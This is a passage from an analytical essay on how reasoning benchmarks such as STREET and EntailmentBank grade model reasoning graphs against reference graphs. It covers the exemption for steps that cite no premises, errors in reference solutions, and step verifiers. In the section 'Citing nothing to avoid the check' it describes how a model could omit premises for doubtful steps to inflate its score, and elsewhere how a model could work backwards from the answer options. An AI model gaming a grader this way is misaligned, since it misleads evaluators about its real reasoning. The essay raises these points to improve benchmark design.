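The AR-LSAT sample would cause a different problem. Its step "Answer is 22" cites nothing (22 is the number of the fragment with option E), and its final step, "The answer is E)", cites only that step. Deleting "Answer is 22" would leave the final step without premises, so a script that repeated the rule until no unanchored steps remained would delete the answer too.

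### The case for the exemption

Whether to state a well-known fact is mostly a matter of style. One solver writes that an hour has 60 minutes and then divides by 60, and another just divides. Their reasoning is the same, so a benchmark that required the stated fact would partly test whether a model chooses to state the same facts as the annotators.

Counting unanchored steps would also require a second alignment method, based on wording or position, for these steps alone. STREET aligns steps by their ancestors, and unanchored steps have none. In the bird problem, the script would therefore have no basis for choosing whether to compare a fact that a model has written with step (9) or step (12).

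Models should rarely need outside facts in STREET. Ribeiro and colleagues chose tasks in which the question and context contain most of the necessary knowledge, and for ARC they added the supporting facts from EntailmentBank to the context. When they classified a sample of 100 reference steps by type of inference, only one stated common knowledge.

That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample has 20 steps from each task, and the reference steps in SCONE and ARC are built from sentences in the question. Steps without premises are therefore likely only in the other 60, and one case in 60 is compatible with a true share of up to about 9 per cent. The classification also didn't count premises, so its common-knowledge category would exclude a heading, which cites no premises but doesn't state common knowledge.

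Another published figure is that more than 96.5 per cent of the nodes have at least two incoming edges, so at most about 5,300 of the 151,093 steps can have no premises. If all of those steps were in the three tasks that people annotated, they would make up more than a third of the steps there. The real share is probably much smaller, since many steps in the printed samples have exactly one premise.

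### What the exempt steps contain

The AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT samples have 13 steps between them. Three are unanchored, and only one of those states a fact.

The rule was designed for steps like "In 1 hour there are 60 minutes". The heading about miles and kilometres makes no claim, so a model can't get it wrong and shouldn't have to reproduce it. Exempting the heading is clearly right, though the stated reason doesn't apply to it.

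The step "Answer is 22" is harder to defend. It picks one of five options without citing the puzzle's conditions or any earlier step. The guidelines for annotators required a step's premises to contain all the information needed for the conclusion to follow. A statement of the length of an hour meets that requirement with no premises, but the choice of an option in a logic puzzle doesn't.

Here the exemption means that the script won't compare the step in which a model might guess. If a model's other steps match the reference and it then picks an option at random, it will be right one time in five. This matters on AR-LSAT, where most of the right answers were due to chance.

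### Whether a later step exposes a false fact

In arithmetic, a false fact usually changes the numbers in the next step. If a model writes that an hour has 100 minutes and uses this, its next step contains 100 where the reference contains 60, so the two steps do not match under σ. The final answer is probably also wrong, which would set both graph scores to zero.

A false fact can contain the same numbers as the true one. The bird reference multiplies 540 miles per hour by 60, which would be correct only if a minute had 60 hours. A model that stated this false fact would have a consistent argument for the reference's answer, and every step that the script compares would match. Even if steps without premises weren't exempt, σ would accept the false fact, because it compares only numbers on this task and the true and false versions both contain 1 and 60.

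A model can also generate a false statement and then not use it, for example by writing that an hour has 100 minutes and dividing by 60 in the next line. The later steps are correct, so comparing them with the reference cannot reveal the error.

A model can introduce false facts more easily in free text. The ARC sample asks which event occurs on a daily cycle, and the reference combines three supplied sentences to conclude that the sun rising and setting is the event that occurs once per day. A model could first write, without citing a premise, that the Sun travels around the Earth once a day. This is false but supports the right conclusion, so the next step can be identical to the reference. If the script deletes unanchored steps and their edges, the model gets full marks even if its next step cites the false claim.

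Removing the exemption wouldn't really fix this case. The claim about the Sun has no counterpart in the reference, so the script would penalise it as an extra step. But the script would penalise a true extra fact, such as the Earth turning on its axis once a day, by the same amount.

### Citing nothing to avoid the check

The model under test writes the zero itself, so its output determines which steps are exempt. Exempting a step that the reference also contains doesn't raise its score. In Natalia's problem, a wrong calculation for May lowers graph similarity to 0.92 if the final answer is still right. If the model cites no premises for that calculation and the script deletes it, the graph lacks one node and three edges, and similarity drops to 9/13, or 0.69.

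Omitting premises does raise the score when a model adds extra steps. Suppose a model adds a doubtful remark to an otherwise perfect solution of the same problem. If it cites fragment (1) for the remark, its graph has one extra node and one extra edge, and similarity falls to 13/15, or 0.87. If it cites nothing, similarity stays at 1. A model trained to maximise this score could learn to leave out the premises of any claim that the reference might not contain.

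One remedy is to have a different model determine the premises. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models identify the earlier steps on which each step of a mathematical solution depends. On GSM8K problems, GPT-4o found 94 per cent of the premises, and 86 per cent of those it listed were correct. On harder competition problems, the figures were 90 and 69 per cent. The reference premises came from another language model, o1-preview, but the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and disagreed with the premises in only four.

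Their definition of a premise also suggests a better criterion for exempting steps. A step's premises must be sufficient to verify it, and removing any one of them must make verification impossible. By this definition, "an hour has 60 minutes" needs no premises, but "Answer is 22" does, so citing none for it is an error. A benchmark could therefore exempt an unanchored step only if a checker can verify it without premises, and count the others as unsupported.

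### Scoring facts and inferences separately

EntailmentBank avoids most of the problem by supplying the facts, so its models can choose an irrelevant fact but can't invent a false one. A separate score for leaves measures how well they choose facts. The largest T5 model scored 89.1 on leaves when the supplied facts included irrelevant sentences, and 39.9 when the facts came from a search of the whole corpus.

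This separation is useful because models often fail to choose the right facts. Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 imperfect trees and found that about half had wrong or missing leaves, while about 20 per cent had the right leaves but invalid steps. One model had to explain why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide and left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so it couldn't conclude that animals are their food. But these were mostly failures to use the right fact, and they don't show how often a model would make up a wrong one.

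EntailmentBank's alignment would treat a step without premises much more harshly than STREET does. Such a step has no leaves to compare, so the alignment would assign it to the dummy node. "In 1 hour there are 60 minutes" would then count as a wrong conclusion and lower precision.

False facts are again a concern when a model has to write its own. Dalvi and colleagues trained one version of their model to generate whole trees from only a question and its answer. Every leaf in such a tree is an unanchored statement, such as that icing an injured body part can reduce the pain. In a sample, about 35 per cent of the trees were valid and did more than repeat the question. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that models like this sometimes produce false or nonsensical facts, and propose checking the facts with existing verification methods and generating a new explanation if a fact fails.

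Another option is to label each reference step by what it requires and grade each kind separately, so that a missing fact lowers the knowledge score without making the model's inferences look worse. Huang and colleagues do this in *MM-THEBench*, where 15 per cent of the reference steps involve knowledge, 50 per cent perception and 60 per cent reasoning. The shares add up to more than 100 because a step can have more than one label. Recognising the Eiffel Tower in a picture, for example, takes both perception and knowledge. GPT-5 scored 81.7 on knowledge, 68.4 on perception and 77.0 on reasoning, and knowledge was the highest of the three scores for 12 of the 14 models.

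But the judge checks for hallucinations item by item, using a list derived from the reference steps, so it could miss a false fact unrelated to any item.

Zhang and colleagues sort statements by function rather than by number of premises, so a fact that gets a node counts towards recall like any other node. Their rules would probably keep the statement about 60 minutes in STREET's samples and drop the heading, which has no mathematical content. "Answer is 22" would not get a node separate from the final answer.

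Their method also covers some statements that match no node. It counts a false claim as harmful if the claim concerns a quantity or relation in the reference graph. People checked the actions that the language model had marked as harmful and found that about 90 per cent of the verdicts were right. The method would probably catch a wrong remark about the number of minutes in an hour if that number is in the graph, whether or not the model cites anything for the remark.

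### How often errors come from false premises

Mukherjee and colleagues built a data set of 607 solutions to mathematical problems, mostly to test whether knowing the premises helps a model find errors. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the solutions, and GPT-4o inserted errors into 190 of them. o1-preview then labelled every step:

| Label | Steps | Share of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
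| Correct | 2,134 | – |
| Mathematical error | 321 | 21% |
| Logical inconsistency | 443 | 29% |
| Accumulation error | 741 | 49% |

An accumulation error is a step that would be fine by itself but rests on a faulty earlier step. About half of the faulty steps therefore had a false premise. That premise may come from an addition mistake three lines earlier, so it doesn't follow that half of the mistakes were factual errors.

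Unsupported assumptions are counted as logical inconsistencies, along with invalid deductions and false equivalences. They therefore make up at most 443 of the 764 original errors (58 per cent), and probably far fewer. The inserted errors also distort the proportions, because the errors GPT-4o chose to insert may not resemble the mistakes that models make themselves.

The same study does give a reason to keep unanchored steps. When GPT-4o received the whole solution up to a given step, it correctly labelled only 13 per cent of the accumulation errors in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers. When it first identified the premises and checked each step against those alone, a program could follow the edges from faulty steps to the steps that relied on them, and the share rose to 45 per cent. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 12 to 58 per cent. If the faulty step is a false fact and the script has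 deleted it along with its edges, the program cannot find the steps that depend on it, and they all look sound.

Huang and colleagues' results are more favourable to the exemption. They found that hallucinations involving only knowledge were relatively rare, and that errors in reasoning were more closely associated with wrong answers than errors in perception alone. But only about a quarter as many reference steps involved knowledge as involved reasoning, so models had fewer chances to make knowledge errors. A step that combined a false fact with another kind of error was also counted in a mixed category.

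Huang and colleagues broke down the errors of only one model in detail, GLM-4.1V-Thinking, and most of its knowledge errors concerned specialised knowledge rather than common sense. The exemption is probably safer for common knowledge, such as the length of an hour, than for a claim about chemistry or medicine.

### A measurement that would settle it

Neither study counts false facts among steps that cite nothing, which is the number the dispute depends on. To get it, researchers could collect solutions from several current models and have people label each unanchored step as a true fact, a false fact, a heading or an unsupported conclusion. They would then score every graph with and without the exemption and count two things:

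- graphs that match the reference only because of the exemption and contain a false fact or an unsupported conclusion
- graphs that match only because of the exemption and are entirely sound.

The first number measures the harm the rule does, and the second measures its benefit. Arithmetic and free text need separate counts, because many false facts in arithmetic show up as changed numbers. Graphs that match under both versions also need checking, because a reference that contains an unsupported jump, like the AR-LSAT sample, can match model output with the same jump.

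If 300 matching graphs contained no false facts, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that the true share of matching graphs with false facts was below about 1 per cent. Only 10 per cent of GPT-4's graphs matched on GSM8K, so at that rate they would need about 3,000 solutions to collect 300 matches, or roughly three for each of STREET's GSM8K questions.

Inserting false facts into correct solutions would take less work but could give a misleading answer. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4o labelled 87 per cent of steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors, but only 65 per cent in the small model's own wrong solutions. Inserted false facts would probably also be easier to notice than those a model produces itself, so using them would underestimate how often false facts go unnoticed.

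## Whether one reference graph can stand for all valid reasoning

Even a perfect similarity function could only determine whether two steps are the same. A benchmark that grades steps this way relies on the assumption that a step unlike the reference is worse. This assumption fails if a question has several good solutions and the reference contains only one, or if the reference is wrong.

### EntailmentBank's defence

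Dalvi and colleagues openly assume that one reference tree can stand for all valid ones. By their definition, a tree is valid if every node follows from its children, yet they accept only the reference tree and its reorderings. They defend this by limiting the facts a model can use. In the easiest version of the task, the model receives only the facts in the reference, so it has little material for a different argument. They think a different valid tree is still unlikely when they add irrelevant sentences to those facts. In the hardest version, where the model searches a whole corpus, they first remove the few sentences that closely resemble the reference's facts. They concede that these measures aren't foolproof.

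Even when the facts are limited, a model can group them in many ways. It can join three facts in one step, or join any two and then add the third, which makes four possible trees. Four facts allow 26 trees and five allow 236. The average reference tree has between four and five leaves. Most groupings make no sense, because two unrelated facts rarely yield a useful conclusion, but one sensible alternative is enough to cause a false non-match.

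### One step split into two

Dalvi and colleagues themselves give the simplest case, in which the reference derives the hypothesis from three sentences in one step and the model does it in two. The three facts from the earlier mirror example can serve as the sentences: (1) reflective objects reflect light waves, (2) a mirror is a reflective object, and (3) a torch produces light waves.

Suppose the reference combines sentences 1, 2 and 3 in one step to conclude that a mirror reflects the light of a torch. The model first combines sentences 1 and 2 to conclude that a mirror reflects light waves, then adds sentence 3. Both arguments are valid and use the same facts, so the F1 for leaves is 1. But a step counts as correct only if it cites the same inputs as the reference step it is matched to. The reference step cites {1, 2, 3}, while the model's steps cite {1, 2} and {the intermediate conclusion,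 3}. Neither matches, so precision is 0/2, recall is 0/1 and the F1 for steps is 0.

The annotators' guidelines called for fine-grained steps with a single inference each, so the model arguably followed them better than the reference did.

Larger trees can differ in more ways. Dalvi and colleagues show two trees that explain why a chocolate bar changes shape when it melts in the sun. Both trees are valid and have the same leaves, but their intermediate conclusions differ, and the model's tree also gets 0 for its steps.

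Differences in step size affect other benchmarks too. They lowered the graph similarity of the merged solution to the problem about Natalia's clips, and they cap recall in CRYSTAL when a model writes fewer steps than the reference. *PRISM-Physics* gives credit for skipped formulas that lead to a matched one, but a correct formula from a different derivation still has no reference formula to match.

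### How often people disagreed with the score

Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen trees from the easiest version of the task by hand and judged 58 per cent entirely correct. The script, which compared trees with the reference, marked 35.6 per cent entirely correct. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true share of correct trees could be between about 44 and 71 per cent, so there is clearly a gap, though its size is uncertain. The 35.6 per cent also seems to describe the whole test set rather than the same 50 trees.

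Another sample contained 50 trees that the script had marked as imperfect, and about a quarter of them were valid. The most common reason valid trees were wrongly marked down was that the model had structured the same sentences differently. Some of the other errors may come from BLEURT, which rejects about 12 per cent of correct conclusions.

The two samples agree fairly well. If the script rejects 64 per cent of trees and a quarter of those are valid, about 52 per cent of all trees are valid, which is within the sampling error of the first estimate.

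Dalvi and colleagues also break down the scores by the number of steps in the reference tree. These are the results for the version with irrelevant sentences:

| Steps in the reference | Questions | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Trees entirely correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 97.0 | 82.2 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 90.5 | 35.0 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 52 | 87.5 | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 38 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 28 | 87.3 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
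| 6 or more | 51 | 76.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 |

Dalvi and colleagues point out that scores fall sharply as trees get larger. Longer arguments are harder, but they also allow more ways to group the facts. From one-step to two-step trees, the F1 for leaves drops by 6.5 points and the F1 for steps by 47. The model still finds most of the right facts, so it is combining them either badly or validly but differently from the reference. Human ratings for each tree size would show which, but the paper reports only overall figures.

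### How people scored on STREET

Ribeiro and colleagues gave expert annotators 100 random test questions from their own benchmark, along with the correct answers, and the annotators wrote the reasoning graphs from scratch. A script then measured how similar these graphs were to the reference graphs. Since the annotators knew the answers, their graphs lost points only for the reasoning.

People scored somewhat lower on AQUA-RAT and AR-LSAT than on the other tasks. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this mainly to the many valid ways of explaining an answer. The similarity function may also lower scores on AQUA-RAT, because a person who writes "half" instead of dividing by 2 has a different set of numbers.

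Ribeiro and colleagues compared these scores with those of T5 and GPT-3 on questions that the models answered correctly. The models scored well by human standards on SCONE and GSM8K. On the other three tasks, the human graphs reportedly scored over 200 per cent higher. This can hardly be right for T5 on ARC, because its correct answers had an average similarity of 0.47, and a score 200 per cent higher would be 1.41, above the maximum of 1. They may have meant twice as high.

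Human scores are a better benchmark than the maximum score of 1. If people average 0.6 on a task, a model that scores 0.55 may reason about as well as they do. But 100 questions spread over five tasks leave only about 20 per task, which is too few to estimate the human average precisely.

### When the reference is wrong

In STREET's AQUA-RAT problem about birds, the reference converts 540 miles per hour to miles per minute by multiplying by 60 instead of dividing. The answer key therefore gives 32,400 instead of 9, which is not among the other options (6,000, 600, 60,000 and 10).

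If a model answers 9, or picks 10 as the closest option, it gets 0 for its answer and therefore 0 for both graph scores, even if every step is right. A model could get full marks by working backwards from the options until it finds a calculation that produces one of them.

In the AR-LSAT sample, the reference graph has the right answer, but one of its steps cites the wrong premises. Seven children have to fit into five lockers, with one or two children in each, so two lockers must be shared. Each shared locker has one boy and one girl. Rachel can't share, so the other two girls, Nita and Trisha, must, and another condition requires Juan to share. The reference step that lists these three children cites the condition about Juan and a condition that Nita's and Trisha's lockers can't be adjacent. The adjacency condition is irrelevant, and the step omits the conditions about Rachel and about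 pairing boys with girls, so a model that cited the right premises would fail graph accuracy.

### Checking human derivations with formal logic

Two printed samples can't show how common such errors are. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) checked a much larger set of references from the P-FOLIO data set. Each problem has premises and a conclusion in English, a translation of both into first-order logic, and a label for whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. Many also have a human-written derivation in which every step cites its premises.

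More than half of the problems with derivations dropped out before the check began:

| Requirement | Problems left |
|---|---|
| None | 1,434 |
| Has a human-written derivation | 871 |
| Label is true or false | 868 |
| A program can parse the formulas | 763 |
| The formal premises support the label | 409 |
| No parenthesis needs repair | 386 |

The largest loss in this process came from 354 problems whose formal premises didn't support their own labels. Simple diagnostics found a likely cause in 208 of them. In 75, for example, the conclusion used a predicate that appeared in none of the premises, and in 45 the names were inconsistent. These errors are in the formulas, so the English versions may still be fine.

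Ansari and Liza then checked the 1,514 steps in the remaining derivations:

1. A language model, o3-mini, translates the conclusion of each step into a formula. It may use only names that already occur in the problem's formulas, and its instructions forbid it to correct wrong steps.
2. Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together, receives the cited premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises.
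3. If the conclusion doesn't follow, Z3 repeats the test with all the original premises of the problem.
4. If it still doesn't follow, the researchers look for the cause by hand.

They also check that the cited premises don't contradict each other, because contradictory premises entail everything.

In one problem, all monitors in a lab are cheaper than their original price, and a monitor called LG34 is in the lab. The derivation cites both facts to conclude that LG34 is cheaper than its original price, and the step passes. The step would fail if it cited only the rule about the lab's monitors, because that rule doesn't establish that LG34 is in the lab.

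| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| Follows from the cited premises | 1,075 |
| Follows only from the full set of premises | 191 |
| Doesn't follow: human reasoning error | 21 |
| Doesn't follow: error in o3-mini's translation | 11 |
| Doesn't follow: error in the data set's formulas | 7 |
| Not checked: no usable translation | 143 |
| Not checked: missing earlier step or similar fault | 66 |

Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3 per cent) passed every check and established the required conclusion. Ansari and Liza warn against treating this pass rate as a measure of how well people reason. Z3 checked 1,305 steps, and only 21 (1.6 per cent) contained a human reasoning error.

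Missing premises were much more common. One derivation concludes that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cites the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but not the premise that he was a German politician.

In one of the reasoning errors, a premise denies that the Harry Styles song "As It Was" is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that the song isn't from the 12th century. That is true of the real song, but it doesn't follow from the premise, because denying that two claims are both true doesn't deny each of them.

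The other errors came from the formulas. In one problem, "Wildfeed" is a property in the data set's formulas, but o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing, so a valid step failed. In another, Bob is a businessman in the English premise but only a business person in its formula, so Z3 couldn't derive that he is a businessman.

To check whether bad translations had also let steps pass, Ansari and Liza read 50 of the steps that passed. They judged 46 translations faithful (92 per cent, with a margin from about 81 to 97). Three were stronger than the original claim, and one changed its meaning.

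For graph matching, the missing premises matter more than the few reasoning errors. A rule like STREET's graph accuracy requires a model to cite the same nodes as the reference. About one in seven checked steps in P-FOLIO cited insufficient premises, so a model that cited everything it needed would fail to match those steps. The 191 steps could affect at most 173 of the 386 derivations, because only 173 had a step that didn't pass. Ansari and Liza didn't score any models against these references, so the effect on grades is unknown, and STREET's references may be more or less complete than P-FOLIO's.

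### Accepting several reference paths

A benchmark can accept more than one solution. PRover's scoring already counted a match with any of its reference proofs, but this is fair only if the list is complete. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets a complete list by constructing each problem backwards. A program starts with a conclusion, picks a form of argument that would establish it, and adds the premises that this form needs. It does the same for some of the new premises, then goes back to an intermediate conclusion and gives it a second, separate justification. To prevent accidental extra proofs, each new premise gets its own symbol unless the program deliberately shares it. A language model then rewrites the formulas as a story, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks the logic.

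The resulting 900 problems have between 2 and 19 proofs each. In the paper's illustration, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint, or a security escort. Wu and colleagues count two proofs as different only if they rest on different minimal sets of premises, where removing any premise would break the proof. A model that splits one step into two without changing the premises is therefore using the same proof.

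A model that picked one of n valid proofs at random would match a single reference with probability 1/n, which ranges from about 5 to 50 per cent on these problems.

To grade an answer, a language model translates each step into a formula. Prover9 then checks that each step follows from the premises it cites and that the conclusion follows from the premises used. This method agreed with human experts on 98.8 per cent of steps and 95.2 per cent of whole proofs. Three language model judges agreed with the experts on only 77 to 87 per cent of steps, even though they also received a reference.

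The best version of the method translated the steps with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had also helped write the problems. This overlap explains little of the result, since a version with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 97.6 per cent. The controlled language of the problems probably helps more. On P-FOLIO, where people wrote the steps, o3-mini produced no usable translation for 9 per cent of them.

A complete list of proofs also makes it possible to measure how many of them a model can find. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model tested, found at least one valid proof for 96.1 per cent of problems but only 59.6 per cent of all proofs. The share of proofs it found fell from 70.0 per cent on problems with two to four proofs to 48.5 per cent on those with eight or more.

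Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack the ambiguity of real reasoning and that checking so many proofs takes a lot of computation. The method also can't supply a complete list for existing questions, because nobody can list every valid explanation of something like why melted chocolate changes shape.

### Fixing part of the graph in advance

Another way to limit valid alternatives is to give the model part of the reference graph. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought*, do this for a related task, in which a model reads passages from a scientific paper and reconstructs the structure shown in one of its diagrams. Because a text can have several equally valid structures, for example if one reader merges two nodes that another keeps separate, they use two tests. In one, the model receives all the nodes and adds the links, and in the other it receives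 the links and fills in the nodes.

The researchers also selected texts with a fairly clear reference structure. They had five doctoral students infer a structure from each text and excluded texts where the result differed substantially from the reference. Together with automatic checks and a limit on complexity, this reduced the 672 pairs of texts and diagrams that had passed an earlier expert review to 87. This selection makes the scores fairer but leaves out the texts on which readers disagree most.

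Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 for links, at 86.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for nodes, at 58.1. Wang, Ye and colleagues conclude that finding the nodes is far harder than linking them. But the node score is the average similarity in meaning between generated and reference nodes, so it isn't on the same scale as an F1 and doesn't give the percentage of nodes that were right. A correct node can still lose marks for its wording.

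In Natalia's problem, this method would give the model the step "48/2 = 24 clips in May" and have it identify which premises support that step. All models would then divide the problem into the same steps, but they would no longer have to do the calculation themselves.

### Checking each step against its own premises

A third remedy drops the reference and checks whether each step follows from the premises it cites. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), an early example of this approach, suggests that irrelevant premises distract a language model that checks a whole solution at once. It therefore has the solution list the smallest set of premises needed for each step and gives the verifier only those premises.

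If a solution doesn't cite premises, another model can add them. Mukherjee and colleagues tried asking for all of a step's premises at once, and also asking separately whether each earlier step is a premise. The second method takes nine queries for the tenth step.

A step may depend on an unstated premise, such as the fact that a father is a parent, which must be given to a logic solver. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that prompts a language model for the missing premises and keeps those consistent with what the solution has established so far. *LogicTrack* (2026) makes unstated knowledge a separate part of each step and checks the step before the model writes the next one. But a consistent premise can still be false. The claim that a minute has 60 hours could pass a consistency test if nothing else in the solution contradicts it.

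Checking steps separately has worked best on long mathematical proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as a series of short modules, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The model checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. A final call to the model identifies which reported errors are serious and locates them in the original proof.

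In one olympiad proof, a lemma establishes that a set can't contain both a number d and −d. A later lemma infers from this that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The error is easy to see when the premise and conclusion are side by side, but they may be pages apart in the original proof.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the modular method on *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of 200 AI-written solutions to very hard competition problems, in which people labelled each step as right or wrong. They ran GPT-5.4 mini up to eight times on each proof and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The method found about 90 per cent of the wrong steps. A judge that read whole proofs found about as many but flagged more correct steps. The modular method did much better than the judge at finding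 errors in 100 research papers, which contained 109 errors that their authors had later corrected.

Each extra run can add flagged steps but never remove any, so more runs catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. The rewriting can also introduce an error, or repair one without anyone noticing. To reduce this risk, Barkallah and colleagues can have the model compare its version with the original and correct any differences.

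### How well current verifiers find wrong steps

*Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models on *Hard2Verify* without modules. It used balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong steps a verifier flags and the share of right steps it accepts.

| Model | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |

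Opus flagged only 62.5 per cent of the wrong steps, and its balanced F1 implies that it also flagged about 10 per cent of the correct ones. A panel of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16 per cent of the cost of Opus.

BLEURT's sensitivity and specificity on EntailmentBank's sample would give a balanced F1 of about 84, which is close to GPT-5.4's score. But GPT-5.4 was checking olympiad proofs, a much harder task than comparing two sentences about school science. Verifiers may do better on ordinary arithmetic.

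The score a verifier gives also depends on how readily it rejects steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats this strictness as a property that researchers can adjust. A stricter verifier would lower every model's score, as would a higher BLEURT cut-off.

Verifiers also have to handle steps that rest on an earlier mistake. *Hard2Verify* counts these steps as wrong, but they would pass a check against their cited premises because they follow from them. If the verifier has caught the original mistake, a program can find such steps by tracing the edges from it. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), finding the earliest wrong step remains difficult even for strong verifiers.

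### Whether the step was needed

A step can follow from its premises without helping to solve the problem. In Natalia's problem, the remark that she sold fewer clips in May than in April is valid, but the solution doesn't need it. A model could write dozens of such remarks and pass every validity check. Comparison with a reference graph penalises these remarks, but also penalises useful steps missing from the reference.

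*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024) deals with this by labelling relevance separately from correctness, so annotators can mark a step as correct but irrelevant. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs neither annotators nor a reference. They call a solution logically closed if every node except the final answer feeds into a later step. If the answer is also right, they count the solution as perfect reasoning.

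One of their problems is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. The equation requires x > 1 and k > 0, and removing the logarithms gives x = 1 ± √k. Only 1 + √k is greater than 1, so every k from 1 to 300 works and the answer is 300. One path to this answer contains the claim that there are always two solutions, but later abandons it. The path isn't logically closed because nothing in the correct derivation uses that claim.

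The test accepts any route to the answer, including one that no annotator thought of. But it can't detect unnecessary steps that feed into later ones, such as doubling a number and then halving it. It also relies on the model citing only premises it actually used. A model could pass by citing the remark about May and April as a premise for its final answer. *LogicGraph*'s definition of a minimal set of premises would identify an unnecessary fact, because the conclusion would still follow without it, but testing this requires formulas and a solver.

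### Separating error from difference

EntailmentBank's figures give a rough estimate, for one model, of how many low scores reflect errors. The script rejected 64.4 per cent of T5's trees. If 58 per cent of all the trees were valid and the script accepted only valid ones, then 22.4 per cent of all the trees were valid but rejected. About a third of the rejected trees were therefore valid but different from the reference, and the other two thirds contained an error.

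That proportion would change with a better model. The script accepted about 61 per cent of T5's valid trees (35.6 out of 58). The next table assumes that the script accepts the same share of every model's valid trees and no invalid ones.

| Trees that are valid | Trees that match the reference | Rejected trees that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 14% |
| 58% | 36% | 35% |
| 80% | 49% | 61% |
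| 95% | 58% | 88% |

Under these assumptions, a weak model's low score mostly reflects errors, while most of a strong model's rejected trees are valid. The effect is probably larger for models that haven't trained on the references, because they are less likely to divide an argument as the references do. This may be why 42 of GPT-4's 47 correct answers came with graphs that didn't match the references when the *SEER* study tested it on 50 GSM8K questions.

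Measuring the proportion directly would require people to judge the models' graphs without seeing the reference. For each graph that doesn't match, they would record whether it contains a wrong or unsupported step. If it has none, comparing it with the reference would show whether the mismatch comes from wording, grouping, a different route, an unnecessary step or an error in the reference. They would also need to check the graphs that match, since the similarity function may have matched wrong steps to the reference.

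Several people should also solve each question independently, and someone should check their solutions before the script scores them. The average score would show how well a valid solution typically does. Ribeiro and colleagues came close to this with 100 human-written graphs, but estimating each task separately would take more graphs. For a share near one half, 50 graphs give a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 400 give about 5. Researchers would have to repeat the measurement for new models, because the table suggests that the share of rejected graphs that are valid rises as models improve.
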